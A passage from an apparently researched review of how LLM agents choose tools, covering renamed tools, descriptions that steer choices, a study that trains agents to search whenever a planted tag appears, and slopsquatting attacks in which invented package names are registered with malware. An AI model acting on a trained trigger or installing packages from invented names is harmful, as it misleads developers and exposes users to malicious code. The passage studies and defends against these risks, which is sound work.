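| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6 | 14.6 | 31.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6 | 11.7 | 25.6 | 16.3 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 | 10.1 | 26.7 | 17.8 | 22.6 | 34.3 |
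| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 13.6 | 20.2 | 28.4 |

Renaming the tool raised the error rate by 16 to 28 percentage points, about three to four times as much as rewording its description did. The last four models are recent and strong, but they answered without reasoning first, so the figures may overstate how often they would fail in normal use.

New argument names mostly caused errors in the arguments. If w is the share of calls with the wrong tool and a is the share of the remaining calls with wrong arguments, the combined error rate is w + (1 − w)a. For Llama-3.1-8B, the combined rate was 46.1% and a was 26.8%, so w was about 26%, not much above the original 22.7%. The same calculation puts w at about 47% when all three parts changed, which is no higher than with a new tool name alone. Llama's errors in choosing a tool therefore came mainly from the name.

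Qi and colleagues explain this by the tool names that models expect. They gave six models requests without any list of tools and sampled ten calls for each request. The models often repeated the same tool name. The researchers then replaced the expected tool with an equivalent one that had a new name and a reworded description. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tool for 18.3% of the requests where its expectation was weakest and 79% of those where it was strongest. When the tool had the expected name, the error rate was about 5 to 6% regardless of how strong the expectation was.

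Errors rose steeply with the strength of the expectation, which is good evidence that learned associations interfered with reading the list. If the new names had only been hard to understand, errors should have risen by a similar amount however strong the expectation was. However, both collections are public, so the tools may have appeared in the models' training data, and the models' expectations may be weaker for a company's private tools.

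Many of the errors after renaming were probably calls to a tool that no longer existed. In the email example, the only other tool searched for recipes. An agent that didn't call `msg_dispatch` probably called `send_email` from habit rather than searching for recipes. The software would reject that call, and the agent could look at the list again. The error rate counts such calls together with calls to a wrong tool that would run.

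The size of the effect also depends on the replacement name. `msg_dispatch` is more obscure than `send_email`, and some of the reworded descriptions are more obscure too. *EO-Gym* (2026), a test for agents that analyse images of the Earth, makes a milder change, replacing only the first word of each name, so that `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. Even one-word changes need care, as one of its rules turns "zoom" into "widen", which could suggest zooming out.

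The tools with similar names raised the error rate by 10 to 17 points. Confusing two such tools is closer to the mistake in the calendar example, because the wrong tool exists and the call would go through. According to *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), Anthropic reported in 2025 that the most common failures were choosing the wrong tool and filling in wrong parameters, especially when tools had similar names.

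The experiment doesn't prove that the names caused the errors, though. Qi and colleagues also gave the added tools descriptions that partly overlapped with the correct tool's, and they didn't test adding the same number of unrelated tools for comparison. A longer list of tools with similar descriptions might cause errors whatever the tools are called.

### Which matters more, names or descriptions?

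Blankenstein and colleagues found that a tool's description mattered more than its name, while Qi and colleagues found the opposite. Blankenstein and colleagues turned the descriptions into nonsense, but Qi and colleagues only reworded them, so the model could still learn what the tool did. The experiments also measured different things. Qi and colleagues counted it as an error when an agent called a renamed tool by its old name, whereas Blankenstein and colleagues measured how choices were spread across services that could all do the job.

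An argument's name can affect which tool a model chooses when the argument has no description. In a controlled experiment in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), five models chose between two email tools with identical tool descriptions. The address argument was named `to` in one tool and `recipient_id` in the other. The models chose the tool with `to` in 89.8 to 99% of trials, but the preference disappeared once both arguments had the same description. Renaming `body` to `message` made little difference to most models, even without argument descriptions.

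The preference for `to` was sensible because a field called `recipient_id` might require an internal identification number, and the user had supplied an email address. The models relied on the name when the documentation was incomplete and stopped when the missing information was added. By contrast, models often failed to use Qi and colleagues' renamed tools even though the descriptions were complete and accurate. The two studies may have used different models, but they also tested different situations. A model choosing between two plausible tools has to compare them, while a model given a familiar request may write a familiar call without consulting the list of tools.

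*When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) studied a related mistake, in which an agent calls a tool from the wrong provider. This happened most often when the wrong tool's name, description and argument list all fitted the request. Agents generally didn't call a tool with an unrelated name, even if its description was copied from the right tool. The main exception was a tool with a matching argument list and a description that claimed authority.

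Descriptions can also affect whether a model calls a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called a tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of episodes on graph problems, depending on which of three descriptions it was given.

Among equally capable tools, the evidence that descriptions steer choices is stronger than the evidence that names do. Several studies support the effect of descriptions, including one in which Faghih and colleagues changed only the descriptions and controlled for order. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) goes too far in calling description quality the main factor in such choices, since DeepSeek's choices in *BiasBusters* depended twice as much on list position as on the service.

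The evidence suggests that names cause outright errors, but it comes mainly from Qi and colleagues' study, where many of the errors were probably calls to missing tools. The claim that an agent will choose an existing but unsuitable tool because its name resembles the request has the least direct support. Testing it would require swapping the names of two tools that do different things, as in the calendar example. None of Qi and colleagues' six conditions does this.

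### Rewriting the text

If agents depend on descriptions, better descriptions should help them. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite descriptions while leaving names and argument lists unchanged. Early training examples included records of how agents had succeeded or failed with a tool, but later ones mostly left them out, so the finished model needs only the tool's existing text.

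With the rewritten descriptions, GPT-4.1 completed 44.6% of requests that needed several steps, compared with 33.5% with the original descriptions. A simpler method, prompting a model to follow general documentation guidelines, achieved 41.5%. On single-step requests, the simpler method did slightly better (61.6% versus 60.7%). Success required choosing the right tool and making a call that ran properly, so the gains include better arguments as well as better tool choices.

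The rewriting helped more when agents had over 150 tools to choose from, reducing the accuracy lost to the longer list by 29% and raising the number of completed requests by 61% on average. On BFCL, it raised the score of Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and stronger model, by at most 1.4 points.

A rewriter that sees only the argument list must guess some of the details it adds. For a service that rates how walkable a place is, the original description was just "Get Walk Score". The model added the permitted range of coordinates, the exact values certain fields accept, and a warning not to use the service for live traffic. These details are useful if they are right, but a wrong one would also be presented as fact, and the agent would have no reason to doubt it.

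Rewriting descriptions can also make tools with similar names easier to tell apart. *JTPRO* (2026) found that 109 of the 500 tools in a collection had names that began the same way as at least one other, such as several starting with `get_page_`. It treats these tools as high-risk because models often confuse them. Its method rewrote 55 descriptions across the collection, but made the descriptions more distinct in only 6 of the 37 groups of similar names.

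*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) takes another approach, renaming tools and their arguments to match what the model would naturally call them. This would avoid the clash that Qi and colleagues describe. But in up to 5.8% of cases, the method proposed the same name for two different components and had to use its next choice for one of them. When a model would naturally give two different tools the same name, that name is a poor guide to which one the task requires.

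### Training models to rely less on names

*Hammer* (2024) tried to train models not to depend on names. It describes how a model might learn that `fetch_data` retrieves user records from a database, then choose a tool with the same name that gets something else from an outside service. To prevent this, *Hammer* replaced the names of functions and their arguments in the training data with random strings, so that the model had to use the descriptions.

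This leaves the model more dependent on descriptions, which a developer can manipulate just as easily. Faghih and colleagues tested ten models, including a later Hammer model, and found that self-praise was highly effective on all of them.

*ToolPRM* (2025) used the same idea for a model that scores partly written tool calls to guide the model writing them. Hiding some of the names during training raised the average BFCL score from 84.9 to 85.6. The gain is small, but BFCL uses ordinary names and mostly measures whether calls are correct. A test with renamed tools would better measure whether the method reduces reliance on names.

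Qi and colleagues ran such a test on RoTTuning, which trains a model on altered names of tools and arguments. The table shows error rates for Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

| Version of the tools | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7 | 14.5 |
| New tool name | 50.4 | 35.3 |
| Reworded description | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Similar names added | 38.0 | 43.1 |

The training made the model better at handling the kind of change it had included and slightly worse at handling the others. Qi and colleagues tested five methods that were trained or adjusted only on the original wording. All five reduced errors with the original names but raised them by 2 to 8.5 points when the correct tool had a new name. A developer who checked only the original version would have concluded that all five were improvements.

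Qi and colleagues' own method uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to detect a clash between the expected tool and the list. It then makes the model give more weight to the listed names and descriptions, without retraining the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, errors with renamed tools fell from 50.4% to 8.6%. The model therefore had the information it needed in most of these cases but hadn't been using it, much like BERT on the misleading sentence pairs. Errors with similar names fell less, from 38% to 24.3%. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers who rent a model through a company's service usually don't have.

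Training can also tie good behaviour to particular names. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (2026), Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to ask the user before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. The models learned to ask with the office tools used in training but did so much less often with unfamiliar shopping tools. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had tied the habit to the tools' names, although the shopping tasks also differed in other ways. Adding each tool's effects to its description helped only a little, so an agent that always asks before deleting a calendar event might still cancel an order without asking.

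## Agents trained to call a tool when a cue appears

The small agents that Kovalenko and Redchych trained seem to have learned a useful habit tied to particular tool names. Training can also link a tool call to a word in the user's request. Yang and colleagues deliberately trained such a link by adding short tags to training questions, which let them measure how strong it was and what it depended on.

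### Rewarding only the final answer

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Their version, called GRPO, had the agent answer each question eight times. An attempt scored 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. GRPO then compares each attempt with the group:

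A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r_i is the attempt's score, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. If A_i is positive, the agent becomes more likely to write what it wrote in that attempt, including its tool calls. If A_i is negative, it becomes less likely to.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets six right, and two of those six include a pointless web search. If a right attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.75, so every right attempt is 0.25 above average, with or without the search. Training therefore reinforces the search along with the rest of the attempt.

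Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, express the problem as a rule. A tool call is worth making if

ΔP > (λ / R) ΔC,

where ΔP is how much the call raises the chance of a right answer, R is the reward for a right answer, ΔC is the call's extra cost and λ is how much that cost counts. Final-answer training sets λ to zero, so even a tiny improvement justifies a call. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on maths, its tool use rose from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds per problem.

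Tool calls don't always increase, however. *Diversity Over Frequency* found that standard training often made agents that reason about images stop using their tools, even as their answers improved. Rewards based on the final answer don't control needless calls. Neither study tested whether a word in the question triggered the calls.

### Adding a tag to one kind of question

Yang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, and gave it a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 maths problems from the DeepMath collection, which usually call for Python.

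In the main experiment, every factual question carried a tag and no maths problem did. There were three tags, each used in its own training run: `Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]`, `[REFERENCE]`, and an instruction to put the final answer between a pair of answer tags, a format common in search-based systems. None of them made a search necessary, but in training they always appeared on questions where searching tended to help.

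The researchers then gave the agent maths problems with and without the tag and measured the difference:

cue effect = search rate with the tag − search rate without it.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that were not in the training data, the agent trained with `[WEB_INDEX_742]` had a search rate of 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. The difference, or cue effect, was 39.2 percentage points.

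| Tag used in training | Test problems | Search rate with tag | Without tag | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[WEB_INDEX_742]` | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 39.2 |
| `[WEB_INDEX_742]` | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 19.9 |
| `[REFERENCE]` | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 20.1 |
| `[REFERENCE]` | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 7.7 |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.5 |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 21.7 |

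The control agent trained on the same questions without tags. Adding the tags at test time raised its search rate by at most 1.8 points, so the words alone had little effect. The agent trained with tags therefore learned during training to search in response to them.

Checking only final answers would have missed the largest effect. The `[WEB_INDEX_742]` agent got 83.0% of GSM8K problems right with the tag and 84.4% without it, although the tag greatly changed how often it searched. The answer-format instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%, but caused far fewer searches on the same problems than the tag did, so it may have hindered the agent in some other way.

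Needless tool calls can lower accuracy, though. Zeng and colleagues gave models a Python interpreter for GSM8K problems they could usually solve without one, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5%. Some of that drop may be an artefact of selection, because the researchers chose problems on which each model had done well without tools.

### The tag's meaning and the agent's progress

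Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, putting code-related tags on the maths problems and checking whether the agent then used Python needlessly on factual questions. The three tags were `[CODE]`, the header of a Python notebook cell, and the line that opens many Python scripts. None of them produced a clear habit. The script line raised Python use by about five points, but it had nearly the same effect on an agent trained without tags.

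There were two possible reasons. The agent may not have learned to use Python well enough for a tag to become linked to it, as its maths accuracy stayed between 45% and 50% while its accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75%. Or the code-related tags may have been weaker cues than the search-related ones.

To separate these explanations, the researchers swapped the tags, putting the code-related ones on factual questions and the search-related ones on maths problems. The table combines all four arrangements. Each entry is the range of cue effects across three tags and two test sets, after subtracting the same tag's effect on an agent trained without tags.

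| Questions tagged in training | Needless calls measured | Search-related tags | Code-related tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Searches on maths problems | 6.7 to 37.8 points | 0.1 to 5.7 points |
| Maths | Python calls on factual questions | −3.4 to 2.7 points | −5.6 to 1.4 points |

The tag's meaning probably explains the difference between the two arrangements in the top row. A tag that suggested searching produced a much stronger habit than one that suggested code, even though both were equally reliable signs of a factual question. The agent learned to search in both arrangements, so its progress can't explain the difference.

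This is the study's most direct evidence about word association. An existing association between the tag's words and searching seems to have helped the agent learn the shortcut, although it had little effect before training.

The difference is slightly less clear than Yang and colleagues suggest. They call the effects of the code-related tags on factual training marginal, at most 3.5 points. But the notebook header reduced searching in the control agent, and subtracting that change gives the header an effect of 5.7 points, close to the 6.7 points of the weakest search-related tag.

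The bottom row gives weaker support to the explanation based on progress. Code-related tags suited the Python tool but produced no habit, as expected if the agent first has to learn to use the tool well. However, the Python experiment also differed in its tags, tool and test questions. Swapping the tags doesn't solve this, because the agent didn't make good progress on maths in any of the runs.

### How often the tag has to be right

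In the main experiment, the tag appeared only on factual questions. Yang and colleagues then put some of the tags on maths problems instead, using the answer-format instruction.

| Share of tagged questions that were factual | Cue effect on DeepMath | Cue effect on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

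In the 80% and 90% runs, occasional counterexamples didn't prevent the habit. The agent saw tagged maths problems during training, but searching on them didn't lower its reward if it still got the answer right.

The sudden drop between 80% and 70% suggests a threshold, but its position is uncertain. Each row comes from one training run with one tag, and reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed alone. The runs were also short, at 30 steps of 64 questions each, so the agent saw each of the 1,000 training questions about twice. More training might produce a habit at 70% or remove the one at 80%.

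### Are more competent agents more vulnerable?

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents may become more susceptible to these habits as they get better at using a tool. A plausible explanation is that the more often an agent searches successfully, the more rewarded searches it has to associate with a tag.

But their experiment compares two tools within one small model, not weaker agents with stronger ones. The agent may have failed to form a Python habit because it seldom used Python in its successful attempts, regardless of how good it was at maths. To test whether competence matters, a researcher would have to train the same agent until it used Python well, then repeat the experiment with the same tags.

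The agent started at roughly the same validation accuracy on both kinds of question, but it developed the habit with the tool whose task it improved on. Under GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a group of eight right answers, because every attempt's reward equals the group average and A_i is zero. An agent that had mastered a task before the tags appeared might therefore be less likely to pick up a new habit than one that was still improving.

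Yin, Sha and colleagues report in *The Reasoning Trap* that strengthening a model's reasoning increases tool hallucination, which they test by offering no tool or only distractors. This fits the idea that better models can make more misplaced calls, but the test doesn't involve a learned cue, so it can't show that competence makes an agent more likely to learn one. It's reasonable to hypothesize that more competent agents are more vulnerable, but Yang and colleagues haven't established this.

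### Similar habits in other training

The closest independent experiment involves image ratings instead of tool calls. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that accepts images, to rate picture quality on a five-point scale. They also used GRPO. Each prompt contained one of two cues, such as the letter A or B. In one version, about 90% of the time, the first cue appeared with better pictures and the second with worse ones. In the control version, the researchers assigned the cues at random.

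The table shows how many points higher the model rated the same picture with the first cue than with the second.

| Cues | Before training | After training with cues that matched quality | After training with random cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| From a good or bad source | 0.24 | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | 0.82 | 1.37 | 0.01 |
| A neutral sentence eight times or once | −0.03 | 0.59 | −0.01 |

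As in the tool experiment, the model learned to depend on a cue that was right about 90% of the time, and the cues with the most relevant meanings had the largest effects. But a cue can work without a relevant meaning, since the repeated sentence had a substantial effect even though it didn't mention quality. The repetition may have been easier to notice than a single letter, or length may have been especially easy for the model to use.

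In the last column, training with random cues nearly eliminated the model's earlier tendency to give too much weight to the supposed preliminary rating. Reinforcement learning can therefore weaken a shortcut as well as create one, depending on whether following the cue brings more reward. This may help explain why *Correlation or Causation* (2025) found the opposite trend. In one group of models in that study, a measure of reliance on spurious features fell from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

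Yang and colleagues, and Li, Zhu and colleagues, used only artificial cues. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an unplanned habit that OpenAI found in its own commercial models. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

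OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. In the tool experiment, by contrast, the agent rarely searched on maths problems unless the tag was present. The goblin case shows that ordinary commercial training can unintentionally reward an irrelevant habit. But that habit was one of style, so the case doesn't show that the same thing happens with tool calls.

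Researchers could study natural training data directly by finding words that already accompany one tool in an agent's training tasks, then adding and removing those words in new tasks that don't need the tool. If a company trained an agent on customer requests, for example, "urgent" might appear mostly in cases that the agent had to pass to a manager. Researchers could check whether adding "urgent" to a routine address change made the agent pass that request to a manager too. They would have to choose a word that doesn't change what the customer needs, which is harder with real requests than with a cue like `[WEB_INDEX_742]`.

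### Penalising needless calls

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the habit by rewarding the choice of tool as well as the answer. For every tool call in training, a second model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question, the name of the tool and what the agent had sent to it. It then judged whether a competent model would need that tool to answer correctly. The agent lost 0.5 for each call that the judge considered unnecessary:

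total reward = answer score − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls.

In the earlier example with eight attempts, the two correct attempts that included a pointless search would now score 0.5 instead of 1. The average score would be 0.625, so those two would be below average and training would discourage them. The four correct attempts without a search would still be above average.

With this penalty, the search rate on tagged maths problems fell to between 0 and 0.3%. Accuracy stayed about the same as that of the agents trained without tags. The largest shortfall was with `[WEB_INDEX_742]` on DeepMath, where the agent got 55.2% right compared with 59.0% for the control, a difference that could be due to chance.

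The penalty stopped the unwanted searches on maths problems. It is less clear whether the agent still searched when it needed to, because Yang and colleagues report the penalty's results only for maths. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would also have a search rate of zero on these problems.

This is especially worth checking because no maths problem in the main experiment carried a tag during training, so the judge could never penalise a search on a tagged one. The penalty's effect must have come from searches on untagged maths problems or on factual questions. The agent may have learned not to search on maths problems in general, which would be ideal, or to search less on everything.

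The judge's standard could also discourage useful searches. The judge could call a search unnecessary because a competent model may know the fact, even though this agent, with 7 billion parameters, needs to look it up. Two such mistakes would reduce the reward for a right answer to zero, the same as for a wrong answer with no searches.

Zeng and colleagues used a simpler penalty of 0.05 for every call in a correct attempt, with no judge. This reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's average tool use on three maths tests from 5.1 rounds to 1.7, while its average accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, however, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. The drop could be chance, but it is also consistent with the penalty having suppressed some useful calls.

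Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, tried to avoid this by testing what the agent can do without tools. At least two of the 16 attempts at each question had to be made with tools disabled. Their method multiplies an attempt's reward by

d + (1 − d)ε,

where d is the share of the 16 attempts that were wrong. The factor ε is 1 for an attempt that uses no more calls than the most economical right attempt, and it shrinks with each extra call. If all 16 attempts are right, d is 0 and the penalty applies in full. If only four are right, d is 0.75, so a right attempt keeps at least three-quarters of its reward however many calls it makes.

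On four sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way matched the correct answers more closely than it did under ordinary GRPO, scoring 51.6 instead of 46.8. It also made fewer tool calls, 2.08 per question instead of 2.87. This shows that the agent could search less without doing worse on questions that often require a search, a kind of result that is missing for Yang and colleagues' penalty.

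Chen, Tang and colleagues didn't test whether their method prevents a model from learning to search whenever it sees a tag, and it might not. If a small model usually gets the tagged factual questions wrong when it doesn't search, the method will treat most searches on those questions as justified. The tag would then still coincide with successful searches throughout training.

Putting the same tag on both kinds of question would remove the correlation. The cue effect almost disappeared when Yang and colleagues divided the tags evenly, and random cues worked similarly well in the image experiment. But a developer can only do this for a known cue, and the researchers knew about the tags in these experiments because they had added them.

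## Software packages that exist only as plausible names

When Qi and colleagues renamed a tool, many of the resulting errors were probably harmless calls to a tool that no longer existed. A coding agent can make a similar mistake by trying to install a software package that doesn't exist, but in that case a stranger can create the package and put anything in it.

### How an agent installs a package

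Programmers reuse packages, bundles of code that other people publish in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The command `pip install requests` downloads the package `requests` from PyPI. An agent with command-line access can run the same command and needs to supply only the package's name. Installing a package can immediately run code from it.

A model can write a package name that suits the task and follows the language's naming habits even though nobody has published the package. The installation then fails, unless someone has since registered the name. Anyone with an email address can register one, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. An attacker can therefore find out which names models tend to invent, publish malware under them and wait for someone to install it. This is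 usually called "slopsquatting", a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

### How often models invent names

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement of invented package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. They collected the install commands in the code, then asked each model which packages the code needed and which would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's January 2024 list.

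The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were of packages that don't exist, under 205,474 different names. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% in Python.

These rates are out of date, and some were probably too high to begin with. Python's built-in modules, such as `os` and `json`, aren't in any registry because nobody needs to install them. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting such modules as invented packages raised Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. They tested only small open models, so the error may be smaller for other models.

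Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries that November.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

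GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

The open model, DeepSeek, no longer stands out from the others, but the commercial models seem to have improved little since 2024. This comparison is rough because Churilov counted names in install commands and import statements and removed several kinds of false alarm, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models to list packages.

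None of these models could look anything up, but a working agent often can. The closest measurement of the difference this makes concerns GitHub repositories. A repository's address contains an owner and a name, but users usually mention only the name, so the model has to supply the owner. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models without search for the command to copy a repository. The models named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for ten projects from 2025, but only 0.9% of the time for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018.

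The researchers also gave such requests, about five recent projects, to the coding agent Cursor CLI, running on three models. The agent got the address right 93.4% of the time when it searched the web first and 0.9% of the time when it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address. The agent decided whether to search, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways, but it could hardly have guessed the projects' owners without searching.

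### The same invention again

An attacker can use an invented package name only if it comes up again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%, so many invented names are stable for a given model and prompt.

In that study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model. But Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models had invented. A malicious package under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries block some of the names.

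### Two names that became real

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado tested the danger with `huggingface-cli`, a Python package name that models kept recommending. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool by that name, but the tool comes in a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package named `huggingface-cli` and reports more than 30,000 authentic downloads in three months. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the installation instructions for one of Alibaba's projects used the wrong name.

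It isn't clear how many of the downloads resulted from models' advice. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, with the same caveat. Lanyado uploaded a second package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners, but doesn't report how many times it was downloaded. People who knew the tool's name could also have guessed that the package shared it.

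The second case involves agents more directly. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes registering `react-codeshift` on npm on 14 January 2026. Nobody had published a package with that name, yet 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions to run it. Eriksen traced the instructions to a batch of 47 model-written "skills" (instruction files for agents) that someone had added to one repository in October 2025. Other people had copied the files, and one had translated them into Japanese.

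The empty package got about 74 downloads on the first day and then one to four a day. Eriksen attributes most of the first day's downloads to scanners and the later ones to agents following the instructions. The second explanation is plausible, since an unused package normally gets no downloads after the first day, but download counts don't show who or what ran the command.

If Eriksen is right, only the model that wrote the skills invented a package name, and the later agents copied it from their instructions, as they would have copied a correct one.

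Criminals don't seem to be registering many invented names. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data, 25 belonged to real packages about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware.

### How much of this is word association?

The name `react-codeshift` looks like a blend of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, both of which rewrite code automatically. With `huggingface-cli`, the model seems to have used a tool's name as the name of its package. In both cases the model wrote a name associated with the task without having reason to think the package existed.

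Spracklen and colleagues measured how closely the invented Python names resembled real ones, but they did not count blends. They used edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements it takes to turn one name into another. They also checked for two other sources of wrong names. The first three rows of the table divide up all the invented names, while the last three can overlap with them.

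| Invented Python names | Share |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 edits from a real name | 13.4% |
| 3 to 5 edits | 37.9% |
| 6 or more edits | 48.6% |
| Real package in JavaScript's registry | 8.7% |
| Real package in one of eight other languages' registries | under 1% |
| Former Python package, since deleted | 0.17% |

Few of the invented names are simple misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues also conclude that most are not similar in meaning to real packages, but edit distance can't show this because it measures only spelling. By that measure, "car" is close to "cat" and far from "automobile". A name that blends two real ones can also be some distance from both. Turning `react-codeshift` into `react-codemod` takes five edits, and turning it into `jscodeshift` takes six. A name assembled from the words of the user's request might be far from every real name and still clearly result from word association.

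A small edit distance is also ambiguous, because PyPI has so many packages that a short name is likely to be close to one of them by chance. Churilov therefore counted only names one edit away from a real one, and 54 of the 104 shared invented names still qualified.

Confusion between programming languages explains at most about a tenth of the invented package names. The true share may be lower, because npm had roughly nine times as many packages as PyPI, and an invented Python name made of ordinary words could match an npm package by coincidence.

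Outdated knowledge matters more. All 16 models invented more Python package names when the questions or packages had become popular in the previous year, and models could almost never recall the owners of recent GitHub projects. But missing knowledge explains only why a model has to guess, not what it guesses. In the wrong owners that Spira and colleagues collected, models often repeated the project's name as the owner's. This accounted for 46 to 47% of the GPT models' answers, 15 to 38% of Gemini's and 10 to 16% of Claude's. For a project called `librepods`, owned by `kavishdevar`, five of the six models most often gave the owner as `librepods`.

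Models also follow naming conventions when they invent packages in other programming languages. Go packages usually have web addresses for names, and *Secure or Suspect* (2025) found that models invented addresses in the same form, mostly on GitHub.

Some wrong names may be human mistakes that models memorized. Churilov suggests that tutorials often call a package by an informal name and that several companies train on the same tutorials. This would explain why different models produce the same wrong name, but repeating a memorized name is a different process from composing a new one out of familiar parts.

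When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into their prompts, the rates at which small models invented packages rose by up to 45 points. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls such cases induced, as opposed to natural, because the user has asked for the nonexistent package. These cases show that a model will accept a false premise, but they provide little evidence about which names it would produce unprompted.

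Some models invent package names even though they can usually distinguish those names from real ones. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, and three of them correctly classified real packages and names they had invented more than 75% of the time.

None of these studies tests whether describing the same task in different words changes the invented name to match. Until someone runs that test, the only evidence for word association is the form of the names, which fits that explanation well but doesn't prove it.

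### Why checking the registry isn't enough

Checking that a package exists in the registry before installing it catches an invented name only while the name is unclaimed. Once an attacker has registered the name, the attacker's package passes the check.

Real packages that do the wrong thing also pass the check. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `pip install tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package is `tabula-py`. `tabula` is an unrelated program for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. Like the wrong tool in the calendar example, `tabula` has a name that fits the request, and it installs successfully.

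*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports that half of the 179 "hallucinated" names flagged by its detector already existed on PyPI, including `tabula`, `faiss` and `skimage`. The figure overstates how often the models were wrong, because the software also took names from import statements, and `import skimage` is correct code for the package installed as `scikit-image`. The mistake happens only if a person or an agent then installs a package called `skimage`.

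Getting models to invent fewer package names would help, but it can also make them worse at programming. When Spracklen and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model further on valid answers, the rate at which it invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems it solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. Showing the model relevant real packages lowered the rate only to 12.2%. In Djire and colleagues' tests, a similar method helped in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language.

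A package's age is a better guide to whether a model invented its name than whether the package exists. *Importing Phantoms* counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ended, since the model can't have learned about it. The software around an agent could apply the same rule before installing anything. This would have stopped `react-codeshift`, but not `tabula`. It would also delay genuine new packages that the agent had found by searching, and an attacker's package would eventually be old enough to pass the check for a newer model.

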